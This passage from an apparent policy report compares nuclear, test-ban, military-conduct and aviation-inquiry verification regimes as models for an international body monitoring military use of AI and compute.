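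In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, IAEA inspectors checked the highly enriched uranium in Iraq's research reactor fuel and correctly found that none was missing. But Iraq had already begun a crash programme to take that fuel and make a bomb between inspections. The Gulf War interrupted the work, and the ceasefire terms let inspectors go almost anywhere. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment, and within months the agency had uncovered most of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

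The failure led the IAEA to reform its safeguards. According to Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), the most significant changes came after 1991 and altered how inspectors think about verification. The IAEA (2013) traces the reform to Programme 93+2, which it began at the end of 1993 to consider "a State as a whole" and detect undeclared activities. The programme led to the additional protocol of 1997. A body that tested only the AI models that states chose to submit could miss undeclared models, much as inspectors in the 1980s could miss undeclared nuclear activities.

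### North Korea: a lie in the chemistry

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990, but the inspectors' samples pointed to separations in three different years. Plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. About 4.7 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays within one year, and about 13.5 per cent within three years.

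The chemical analysis showed that North Korea's declaration was false, but not whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or was enough for a bomb. American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like stores for the waste, and examining the waste would have helped to settle the question. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in April.

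The dispute worsened in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods that could have revealed the reactor's history. The IAEA reported that this evidence was being lost. The US government prepared sanctions and studied an attack on the reactor, until former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and helped restart negotiations. Under a deal in October, North Korea froze its plutonium production and let inspectors monitor the freeze.

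North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors at the end of 2002 and has kept them out since, apart from a partial return between 2007 and 2009. The agency still reports on the country's nuclear facilities. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* describes a 2020 report that relied on public information and satellite images.

### Iran: what inspectors can still see

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. By November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment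 plant, its report says* (2026).

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report from June, is the agency's fullest recent account. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the attacks began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but by mid-November 2026 nobody outside Iran had verified the stock for about 17 months.

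The IAEA lost access in Iran in stages. Iran stopped applying the additional protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have not since seen the workshops that make its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. After the 2025 attacks, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Newsday reported that by February 2026 inspectors had visited almost every undamaged facility at least once, but none of the damaged ones. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February, and the agency again stopped its work.

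Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station in June. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that it was the only site they inspected in the quarter before the Board's November meeting. The agency otherwise relies on letters from Iran and commercial satellite images. In early 2026, the images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored much of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked for access to find out whether the vehicles were being used to remove uranium, repair damage or bring in ordinary supplies.

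Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, reports the Iranian ambassador's reply that this reverses cause and effect and blames the victim. Iran also says it will resume full safeguards once conditions allow, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Both sides have a point. Iran is still legally bound to report the material, and it had withheld information for years before anyone bombed it. But a full declaration would now also reveal targets to Iran's enemies. This is an unusually clear case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, which applies here even though the inspectors are neutral.

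Inspectors have also lost access after votes by the Board. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT within weeks of the Board's demand for a special inspection. Iran stopped applying the additional protocol in February 2006, when the Board first referred it to the Security Council, and ended the Cairo agreement in November 2025, on the day the Board passed a further resolution. In June 2026 the Board repeated its finding of non-compliance by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, but again put off deciding when to report it to the Security Council. These states might have shut inspectors out anyway, but a body meant only to help in a crisis would have good reason to leave findings of guilt to someone else.

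### Twenty years of trials before a treaty

Scientists began work on the test-ban network before there was a treaty for it to verify. A 1963 treaty had banned all nuclear tests except those underground, which it left out partly because governments disagreed about whether they could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their seismic recordings. The group included scientists from both sides of the Cold War and left the question of a ban to diplomats.

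The group tested its ideas in three large trials. In 1984 dozens of countries sent one another brief readings, such as wave arrival times, over the network that carries weather data. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings through four experimental data centres. From 1995 stations sent data to a single centre near Washington, much as they now send it to Vienna. When negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they already had a working prototype of its monitoring network.

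The finished network will have 337 facilities in 89 countries. CTBTO (2026) describes four technologies:

- 170 seismic stations record shock waves in the ground.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations pick up sound too low for people to hear.
- 80 radionuclide stations, with 16 laboratories to support them, look for radioactive particles and gases.

*Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, a press release published by Scoop, put the number of certified facilities in the test-ban network at 307. Nine more states must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. They include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, though all three host stations. States may support the network without the treaty in force partly because they use it for other purposes. *CTBTO's Verification System Thwarts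 Nuclear Tests* (Global Issues, 2016) mentions tsunami warnings and the Fukushima accident.

### From a tremor to a bulletin

An underground explosion sends out fast pressure waves and slower shear waves. Below the Earth's crust, pressure waves typically travel at 8 kilometres a second and shear waves at 4.5, so they would reach a station 1,000 kilometres away after about 125 and 222 seconds. The 97-second gap gives the approximate distance to the source. Computers at the International Data Centre in Vienna combine arrival times from many stations to calculate where and when the event happened.

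The first automatic list of events goes to member states within an hour or two. It contains mistakes, so analysts remove false events, add missed ones and issue a corrected bulletin some days later. The centre can then screen out events that were clearly natural. An explosion usually makes weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong pressure waves, and many earthquakes start deeper than anyone can drill.

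Seismic data can show that something exploded, but a large chemical explosion looks much the same as a nuclear one. Radioactive gas, if some escapes, can confirm that the explosion was nuclear. The gas may take weeks to drift to a station, and analysts then use weather models to work out where it came from.

Under the treaty, member states make the final judgement about what an event was. The CTBTO gives them the recordings and its own analysis, but does not declare that a country has tested a weapon. Such a declaration would be an accusation with political consequences, and governments can also consult their own satellites, spies and seismic stations. The arrangement protects the organisation from charges of bias, but a small state without experts has to rely on someone else's interpretation. This may be why the treaty provides for the CTBTO's data centre to screen events and give technical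 help on request.

### Detecting tests, and failing to

According to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the test-ban network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, from 2006 to 2017. In 2006, when the network was far from complete, 22 of its seismic stations detected an explosion of less than a kiloton. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada found traces of radioactive xenon. The stations found no radioactive xenon after the 2009 test. After the February 2013 test, member states received the first data in a little over an hour, before North Korea announced the test, but the stations did not detect radioactive xenon until April.

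North Korea announced every one of these tests, so the network never had to settle a dispute about them. Small explosions are harder to detect. The prototype network recorded the tests India conducted on 11 May 1998 but not the two much smaller ones India announced two days later.

In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, replied that the network had detected nothing that looked like one on the alleged date. It had recorded two very small events, but the data could not establish their cause. Under the treaty, states could request an on-site inspection to resolve such a case, but NTI's *Nuclear Testing* notes that some parts of the verification system will not exist until the treaty enters into force.

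### Whether the reports changed what states did

The clearest case of a monitoring report changing events is North Korea in 1993 and 1994. Without the inspectors' chemical analysis, the United States would have had mainly its own suspicions to show other governments. The finding first made the crisis more dangerous, because it led to the demand that North Korea refused. But it also gave the negotiators something specific to bargain over, and the resulting deal stopped plutonium production for about eight years.

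In 2003 the IAEA reported accurately on Iraq's nuclear programme but could not prevent a war. On 7 March, after more than three months of inspections, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later. The report probably helped other Council members refuse to support the war, but it did not change the minds of the governments that had decided to fight.

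The effect is harder to judge for Iran in 2025. According to the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, the current director general, told the Board days before the attacks that the agency could not ignore Iran's stockpile or give assurance that its programme was exclusively peaceful, and he called for a diplomatic solution. After the bombing started, Grossi said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Governments that disagreed about Iran's intentions could all cite the same IAEA figures. Israel must have prepared such a large operation long before the Board's vote on 12 June, so the vote did not cause the attack, though it may have made it easier to justify.

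A 1997 tremor in the Russian Arctic is a closer parallel to the four-minute alert. On 16 August, seismic stations detected a small event near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's nuclear test site, just after American intelligence had noticed activity there. Some US officials suspected a secret test. Seismologists used recordings from several stations of the future network to locate the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site. In November, a panel of experts convened by the CIA agreed that it was not a nuclear explosion. The outside data dispelled a false suspicion, but the American government took about eleven weeks to accept the result, and no missiles were on alert in the meantime.

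Reporting speed depends on more than the instruments. The CTBTO can send data within hours, while the IAEA reports on Iran once a quarter. Both are fast enough for governments that take days or weeks to decide how to respond, though not for an officer who has four minutes.

### Reports on objects and reports on reasons

The two organisations mostly report quantities, places and events. IAEA analysts map the technical routes by which a state could acquire material for a weapon, but according to the agency's glossary, this exercise "does not involve judgements about a State's intention" to follow any of them.

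Even establishing an object's history can take years. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at sites where Iran said it had never made any. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad. The agency compared them with samples from Pakistani parts and concluded in 2005 that the evidence mostly supported Iran's account. This did not explain why Iran had bought the equipment in secret.

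Knowing that a programme stopped also does not explain why it stopped. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. An American intelligence estimate published in 2007 offered a reason, attributing the halt mainly to international pressure.

The IAEA has worked out why a government made a decision at least once, during the Iraq crisis. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. American officials said they were for centrifuges, citing specifications that seemed too exact for the rockets Iraq said it was building. Inspectors obtained design papers, purchase records and the minutes of committee meetings, and interviewed the engineers. ElBaradei told the Security Council that the evidence supported the rocket explanation and that the agency now understood why Iraq had kept changing the specifications. After the invasion,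 American investigators reached the same conclusion about the tubes' purpose.

This is the best precedent for what the analysts in the alert case want. There, the equivalent evidence would be the software's log, the duty officer's testimony and headquarters' advance orders. But Iraq opened its files under threat of invasion, the inspectors needed months, and they were examining a decision engineers had made about a rocket. No nuclear power has let outsiders examine how its commanders came to order an alert.

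The CTBTO has never explained a state's decision and has no mandate to. Once the treaty is in force, a member could ask another state to clarify a suspicious event, and that state would have to answer within 48 hours. Other states could then use the network's recordings to check the parts of the answer that concern the event itself.

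## The record of regimes that report on military conduct and accidents

Under the Vienna Document, any of the 57 states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) can ask a neighbour to explain unusual activity by its army, and the neighbour should answer within 48 hours. Unlike the test-ban treaty's similar 48-hour rule, this one is already available to states. The document is one of several arrangements that deal with what armed forces do rather than what they own. Others cover surveillance flights, encounters between warships, missile launches and air accidents. The analysts in the alert case are also asking about conduct, so an AI body might learn more from these arrangements than from the IAEA.

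### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is a set of confidence-building measures, steps meant to make states less likely to misread each other. It grew out of the 1986 Stockholm agreement, which the US Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986) describes as a way to make military activity in Europe more open and predictable. In August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk under the Stockholm rules.

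Under the current version, from 2011, states exchange details of their forces every year. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), a state must announce any activity that involves at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and must invite observers if it involves 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. It need not accept more than three inspections a year. The rules mainly cover ground forces, so an alert of air defences and missile crews would probably fall outside them.

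A state worried by another state's unusual activity first sends it a written request for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the worried state can call a meeting with the other state, and then a joint meeting of all members, which can make recommendations. No inspectorate investigates, so the main evidence is whatever the questioned state chooses to say.

Ukraine sent Russia such a request on 11 February 2022. Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, reported that a Russian letter came a few hours after the deadline and that Ukraine refused to count it as a reply. The Russian foreign ministry said there was no reason to use the mechanism because Russia was conducting no "extraordinary" activity near Ukraine, according to Interfax's *Russia refused to attend OSCE Ukraine meeting*. Forty-four states came to the consultation that followed, but Russia did not. It also missed the joint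 meeting on 18 February, six days before it invaded. At that meeting, Ukraine put the Russian force near its border and in Crimea at 126,500 to 150,000 troops, according to the record of the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022). Even the lower figure is 14 times the threshold for giving notice.

Belarus did attend when the Baltic states asked about "Union Resolve 2022", its joint exercise with Russia. It said the exercise was below the thresholds and invited Lithuania and Latvia to observe the last three days. But the record of the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022) shows that it gave no exact troop numbers or date for the Russians' return. Lithuania pointed out that a Belarusian general had said almost the whole army would take part. Russian troops then attacked Ukraine from Belarus, so Belarus's partial answer had been no more reliable than Russia's silence.

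The mechanism seems to have changed few minds. American and British officials already expected an invasion because of their own intelligence, while French and German officials doubted it almost until it began. Several delegations argued that a state with nothing to hide would have answered. They were right about Russia's intentions, but Russia's silence was weaker evidence than they suggested, because Russia had also disregarded the recommendations of an earlier round in April 2021 and had not invaded that spring.

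In an invented example, a government puts the chance of an attack at 40 per cent and thinks that nine in ten states planning one would ignore a request. If only one in ten innocent states would ignore it, silence raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86 per cent. If six in ten innocent states would ignore it, the estimate rises only to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36), or 50 per cent. Silence is strong evidence only where states normally answer, so an AI body that wanted to learn from refusals would have to make requests routine when tensions are low.

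### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies lets members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. The observing state gives 72 hours' notice, officers of the observed state fly along, and any member can obtain the images. Davis reports in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that members made more than 1,500 flights after the treaty took effect in 2002. States could not declare any area off limits and could change a flight only for weather or safety. The flights mattered most to countries without their own satellites, because the flights gave these countries evidence that did not come from a larger ally.

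After Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait in late November 2018, an American aircraft made an Open Skies flight over eastern Ukraine on 6 December at Ukraine's request. Reif (2019), in *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*, reports that observers from seven countries were on board. The US Department of Defense said in its *DOD Statement on Open Skies Flight Over Ukraine* that the flight was timed to reaffirm America's commitment to Ukraine. The flight is therefore better evidence that such flights can show political support than that they reduce misreading. It was also the treaty's only flight that year, because a dispute between Georgia and Russia had kept members from agreeing on quotas.

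The Treaty on Open Skies broke down over disputes about flight restrictions and image sharing. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, and closed a strip along the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States restricted flights over Hawaii in response and left in November 2020, citing Russian violations. Russia then demanded a legally binding promise from the remaining members not to pass images of Russia to the United States. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, sixteen European states rejected this ultimatum. Russia left in December 2021. Nearly a third of all flights under the treaty had been over Russia and Belarus.

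An AI body could face the same dispute over data. A state that lets the body test its systems would want to know whether the results will reach a rival that has submitted none of its own. If the rival's allies were members, the state would find it hard to check that a promise of confidentiality was being kept.

### Encounters at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed each other, crossed each other's bows and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967, the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement, which took effect in 1972. It forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships and requires ships watching an exercise to stay out of the way. Captains use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do, such as launching aircraft. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances,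 but the Americans refused, so the agreement leaves distance largely to the captains' judgement.

After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés, the officers posted to embassies. Once a year, delegations of naval officers review the past year's encounters in private, often with photographs and film. They need not agree on who was at fault. Each side usually has its own record of the event, which limits how far the other can misdescribe it.

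The agreement was tested early, in October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, when the two navies had about 150 ships in the Mediterranean and the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. Soviet ships practised attacks on American carriers, against the spirit of the agreement, but no encounter led to shooting. By one often-cited American count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Détente can't explain the whole decline, because by the early 1980s relations were very bad and the Soviet navy was at sea more often. Nobody knows the total number of encounters, so the count doesn't show what share of them became serious incidents.

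The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. In April 2016, Russian jets flew within about nine metres of the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The crews in both cases understood what the other side was doing.

### Messages between capitals

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow opened in 1988. Each country staffs its own centre day and night, and the two exchange messages in fixed formats that officers can translate quickly. For example, they give at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches, including the planned launch and impact areas. Under early proposals, officers of both countries would have worked side by side in a crisis, but the governments left crisis talks to the leaders' hotline.

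On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said Russia had sent a brief warning through risk-reduction channels, and the Kremlin said it came 30 minutes before the launch. The message presumably helped American warning crews interpret what their satellites detected, though outsiders can't tell how the crews would have interpreted the launch without it.

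A notice also has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia weeks earlier through ordinary diplomatic channels, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Minutes later, the crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

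Radar can confirm a launch notice within minutes by showing whether the missile follows the announced path. The recipient would have no similar way to check a message that a duty officer approved an alert on a machine's advice, and a state preparing an attack could send the same message.

### Accident inquiries that do not assign blame

Civil aviation has the most developed system for investigating fatal mistakes made by people and machines together. The 1944 Chicago Convention set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, and Annex 13 to the convention contains the rules for accident inquiries, whose sole objective is to prevent further accidents. Courts may apportion blame in separate proceedings. Investigators protect cockpit recordings and witness statements from other uses unless an authority decides that disclosure matters more than confidentiality.

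The country where an aircraft accident happened leads the inquiry or delegates it. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each appoint a representative, who may examine the wreckage, hear the recordings and comment on the draft report. If the lead country rejects a comment, the country that made it can have it printed with the report. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one, if possible, within a year.

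One air accident inquiry dealt with almost the same problem that a watch officer faces. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were approaching each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The airliner's automatic collision-avoidance system told its crew to climb, while a Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend. The airliner's crew obeyed the controller, the cargo crew descended as their own system instructed, and the planes collided, killing 71 people. German investigators, working with Swiss, Russian, Bahraini and American representatives, found that the rules on whom to obey were incomplete and contradictory. ICAO changed the rules so that pilots now follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller tells them otherwise.

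The same conflict had almost caused a collision between two Japanese airliners 17 months before the Überlingen crash, but Japan's report on that near-miss came out 11 days after the crash. A body that studied military near-misses would face the same delay, though it could circulate a warning about a design fault before finishing its full report.

### When states shoot down airliners

ICAO's governing Council of 36 governments has also looked into military decisions. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory, and killed all 269 people on board. ICAO's first inquiry had neither the flight recorders nor the Soviet records and could only offer hypotheses about why the aircraft was off course. Russia released the recorders and air-defence recordings after the Cold War. ICAO's second report, in 1993, found that the crew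 had probably left the autopilot on a fixed heading without noticing. Soviet commanders had assumed that the aircraft was an American reconnaissance plane and had not made every effort to identify it.

This inquiry is a closer precedent for the alert case than the IAEA's work on Iraq's aluminium tubes, because it explained both a crew's reliance on automation and an order that commanders gave within minutes. But the explanation came only after ten years and the collapse of the state that gave the order. The Council also ordered an inquiry into the *Vincennes* case.

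The inquiries into Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 with 298 people on board, show how learning from an accident is separated from assigning blame. Ukraine delegated the accident inquiry to the Netherlands, whose investigators concluded in October 2015 that a Buk missile had destroyed the aircraft. They left criminal investigators to determine who fired it. In May 2025, nearly 11 years after the attack, the ICAO Council upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft. Russia denied responsibility and appealed to the International Court of Justice. The Council could decide legal responsibility, but nobody outside Russia has established what the missile crew saw or thought.

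Iran did explain its crew's decision in a similar case. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, one of its air-defence units shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Iran denied responsibility for three days. Its final report said that the unit had moved and failed to realign its radar, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. An operator mistook the airliner for an incoming missile, got no reply from headquarters and fired without permission. Because the aircraft was American-made, the United States could appoint a representative to the inquiry, even though it had killed an Iranian general five days before the shootdown. But Iran was in charge of the investigation, and Canadian experts complained that it had not backed up its account with evidence.

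### Which model fits better

A body concerned with human-machine decisions has strong reasons to follow these regimes. It would examine an act and the reasoning that led to it, which inspectors who count material rarely address. The conduct regimes are also less intrusive, because a state can explain one alert or discuss one encounter without opening its command centres. They fit Vaynman and Volpe's advice to manage behaviour where capabilities are hard to tell apart, and most of them don't require a finding of guilt.

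Some proposals for AI already include similar measures. Imbrie and Kania evaluate measures to prevent or correct misperceptions among the United States, China and Russia and to guard against inadvertent escalation. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommend networks of experts and diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War's "red phones". Their case studies in finance, cybersecurity and public health suggest that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use existing institutions and monitoring.

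Applied to the four-minute alert, however, the regimes would provide very different things, and mostly too late.

| Model | What the analysts could get | When |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document | The rival's own explanation | Up to two days later |
| Open Skies | Photographs of whether forces moved after the alert | Three days later or more |
| Incidents at Sea | An agreed signal that an alert is a drill | At once |
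| Incidents at Sea review | A private discussion of the alert | Up to a year later |
| Risk reduction centres | A standard message that the alert was unplanned | Within minutes |
| Annex 13 | A reconstruction of the machine's advice and the officer's response | A year later or more |

The two fast options depend on the rival's honesty. The IAEA depends on it less because it can check a state's claims against physical evidence. Its inspectors caught North Korea in a lie because the chemical composition of plutonium shows its history. Air accident investigators can similarly use flight recorders, which airlines install before anyone knows there will be an accident. The first inquiry into Flight 007 could establish little because it did not have the recorders.

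An AI body could borrow from both. Each day a military could compute a hash of its decision software's log and deposit the hash with the body. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from it, so the deposit would reveal almost nothing. After an alarming incident, the state could release the relevant part of the log, and the body could confirm that nobody had edited it since the deposit. This would not expose a log that the military had falsified from the start, and a state would release only the logs that helped its case. But it would give leaders who had made an honest mistake a way to support their account, which Iran lacked in 2020.

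Conduct regimes also don't measure what software can do or how often staffs go on alert needlessly. The naval reviews could in principle produce incident totals, but the navies keep the details private, which is probably one reason they speak frankly.

### When goodwill ends

The most serious objection to these arrangements is that they work only as long as states have goodwill. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), Russia suspended the Vienna Document in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and abandoned it permanently in March. It had blocked updates since 2016, and in 2019 it rejected a package proposed by Germany and 33 other states. The Arms Control Association reports that before 2014 Russia wanted to modernise the rules and NATO countries did not.

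Russia gives a different account of who stopped cooperating. In *Russia's military transparency and NATO countries' provocative military activities* (Bushuev, 2025), a Russian diplomat describes Russia's non-compliance as a countermeasure and complains that Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands openly refuse to invite Russia to visits under the document. The order of events weakens this defence, since Russia had failed to answer Ukraine before it invaded. But the complaint shows how reciprocity, which helps sustain such a regime, also speeds its collapse. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise*, Belarus said that inviting observers to the exercise depended on NATO states inviting Belarusian observers to theirs. Bushuev reports that officials from 23 countries, including the United States, observed the Belarusian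 part in the end.

Making the commitments legally binding would not have solved the problem. The Vienna Document is only politically binding, but the Open Skies Treaty is legally binding, and the United States and Russia both lawfully withdrew from it. Iran is legally required to admit IAEA inspectors but has kept them away from its bombed nuclear sites.

Other arrangements continued through hostile periods. The American and Soviet navies kept up their reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the destruction of Flight 007. Russia sent its warning about the Oreshnik while it was fighting Ukraine, which the United States was arming. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quotes Belarusian diplomats who say that Polish and Belarusian air-defence duty officers stayed in contact about drones just before Zapad-2025. That is one party's account, but it is consistent with the other cases.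 All of these exchanges were brief or private, and they served both sides' interest in avoiding a war that neither had chosen.

Graef (2025) still recommends military contacts of this kind for managing escalation in Europe, along with a review of the rules on announcing and observing exercises. An AI body could start with standard messages and private reviews of near-misses, which seem to survive bad relations better than observers and overflights do. They would help against mistakes but not against a planned attack.

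## Systematic comparisons of AI monitoring with earlier regimes

Researchers have also compared AI monitoring with earlier regimes more systematically, by counting treaty provisions, rating individual inspection tools, comparing case studies and reviewing how scholars use the nuclear analogy. Nearly all of this work is about how a body could check whether states comply with an AI treaty. It is only indirectly relevant to whether monitoring would help one state understand another's decisions, but it shows which kinds of monitoring states have accepted and which would be hard to apply to AI.

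### What states have written into treaties

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Some treaties have the parties inspect each other, others create an organisation to do it, and a few assign this to an existing one.

Institutional inspectors, who work for an organisation rather than a rival state, are used in 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties and 4.9 per cent of those in bilateral ones. If these figures cover all 99 mechanisms, they must represent 18 out of 38 and 3 out of 61. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap, although some mechanisms come from the same treaty and so are not independent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' explanation is that two states can arrange to inspect each other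 but a hundred can't easily do so, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. Still, more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors, so the precedent for an AI inspectorate is weaker than the tenfold difference suggests.

Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. But only 21 mechanisms in the same count have institutional inspectors, and a few organisations may account for much of the difference.

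A third finding is that all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means (a state's own tools for watching others, such as satellites) come from bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that such a clause would be new in a multilateral treaty. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites similar language in the test-ban treaty, which is multilateral. The database may leave that treaty out because it has never entered into force.

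Andersson Sundén and colleagues use these patterns to design a monitoring system with three layers. First, a network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any data that companies volunteer. Second, inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the network detected something odd or a member asked. Third, an unexplained change in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector.

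The database records the terms negotiators agreed to, but not how well those terms worked, and it omits treaties they failed to conclude. It is better evidence that a large membership tends to need a secretariat than that this particular design would succeed. In the alert case, the network would help more than the inspectors because it would already be running when the crisis began. But data on a data centre's electricity use can't show whether a duty officer followed a machine's advice.

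### Rating the IAEA's tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Krawec asked how complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need several states to cooperate, who would be willing to run it, and whether it could start within about a year.

- The IAEA's open-source database gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is, and analysts then check the entries. An AI version could cover model releases, patents and chip shipments. Krawec rates its feasibility high, because no government or company would have to consent.
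- Under the voluntary reporting scheme, states tell the IAEA more than the law requires, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI developers already publish system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and tests, and they could add incidents and known cases of misuse. Krawec rates this medium, because it depends on companies' willingness.
- A physical inventory listing itemises all the nuclear material at a facility. Data centres could submit confidential lists of their chips, servers and cooling equipment. Krawec rates this low, because it requires a central body with the power to demand the lists.

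One researcher assigned these ratings by judgement, without a scoring formula. They measure how easily someone could start using each tool, not how much it would reveal. The order might be reversed if the tools were rated on how much they would reveal. A public database contains only what people publish or fail to hide, and the OECD's entry on the Minab strike mostly repeated the news. The inventory is the only one of the three that inspectors could check by counting.

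The database, however, looks more useful for a crisis body than for a treaty inspectorate. Contracts, budgets and officers' articles can show which headquarters has adopted which software, at least in countries that publish them. Krawec also recommends comparing open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements, as IAEA analysts do. A crisis body could use the same method to notice when a military's public claims about human control don't match its training manuals.

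*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) similarly rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips, from deployable now to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records and basic electricity metering are usable today. In cooperative data centres, software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from electricity use alone.

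The tools that a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters on chips to count their operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Ansari argues that such devices don't have to be impossible to break into, as long as any break-in is certain to show, which is also how the IAEA's seals work. The hashed logs suggested earlier for military software use the same idea and require no new chips.

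### Chemical and biological weapons

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements: the IAEA, the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, the OPCW (which oversees the chemical weapons treaty), the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (under which states coordinate export controls). It describes the purpose, powers and decision-making of each, along with a case of suspected cheating. The chemical and biological treaties are the most instructive pair because both ban a whole class of weapons that draw on civilian science, but only the chemical one has inspectors.

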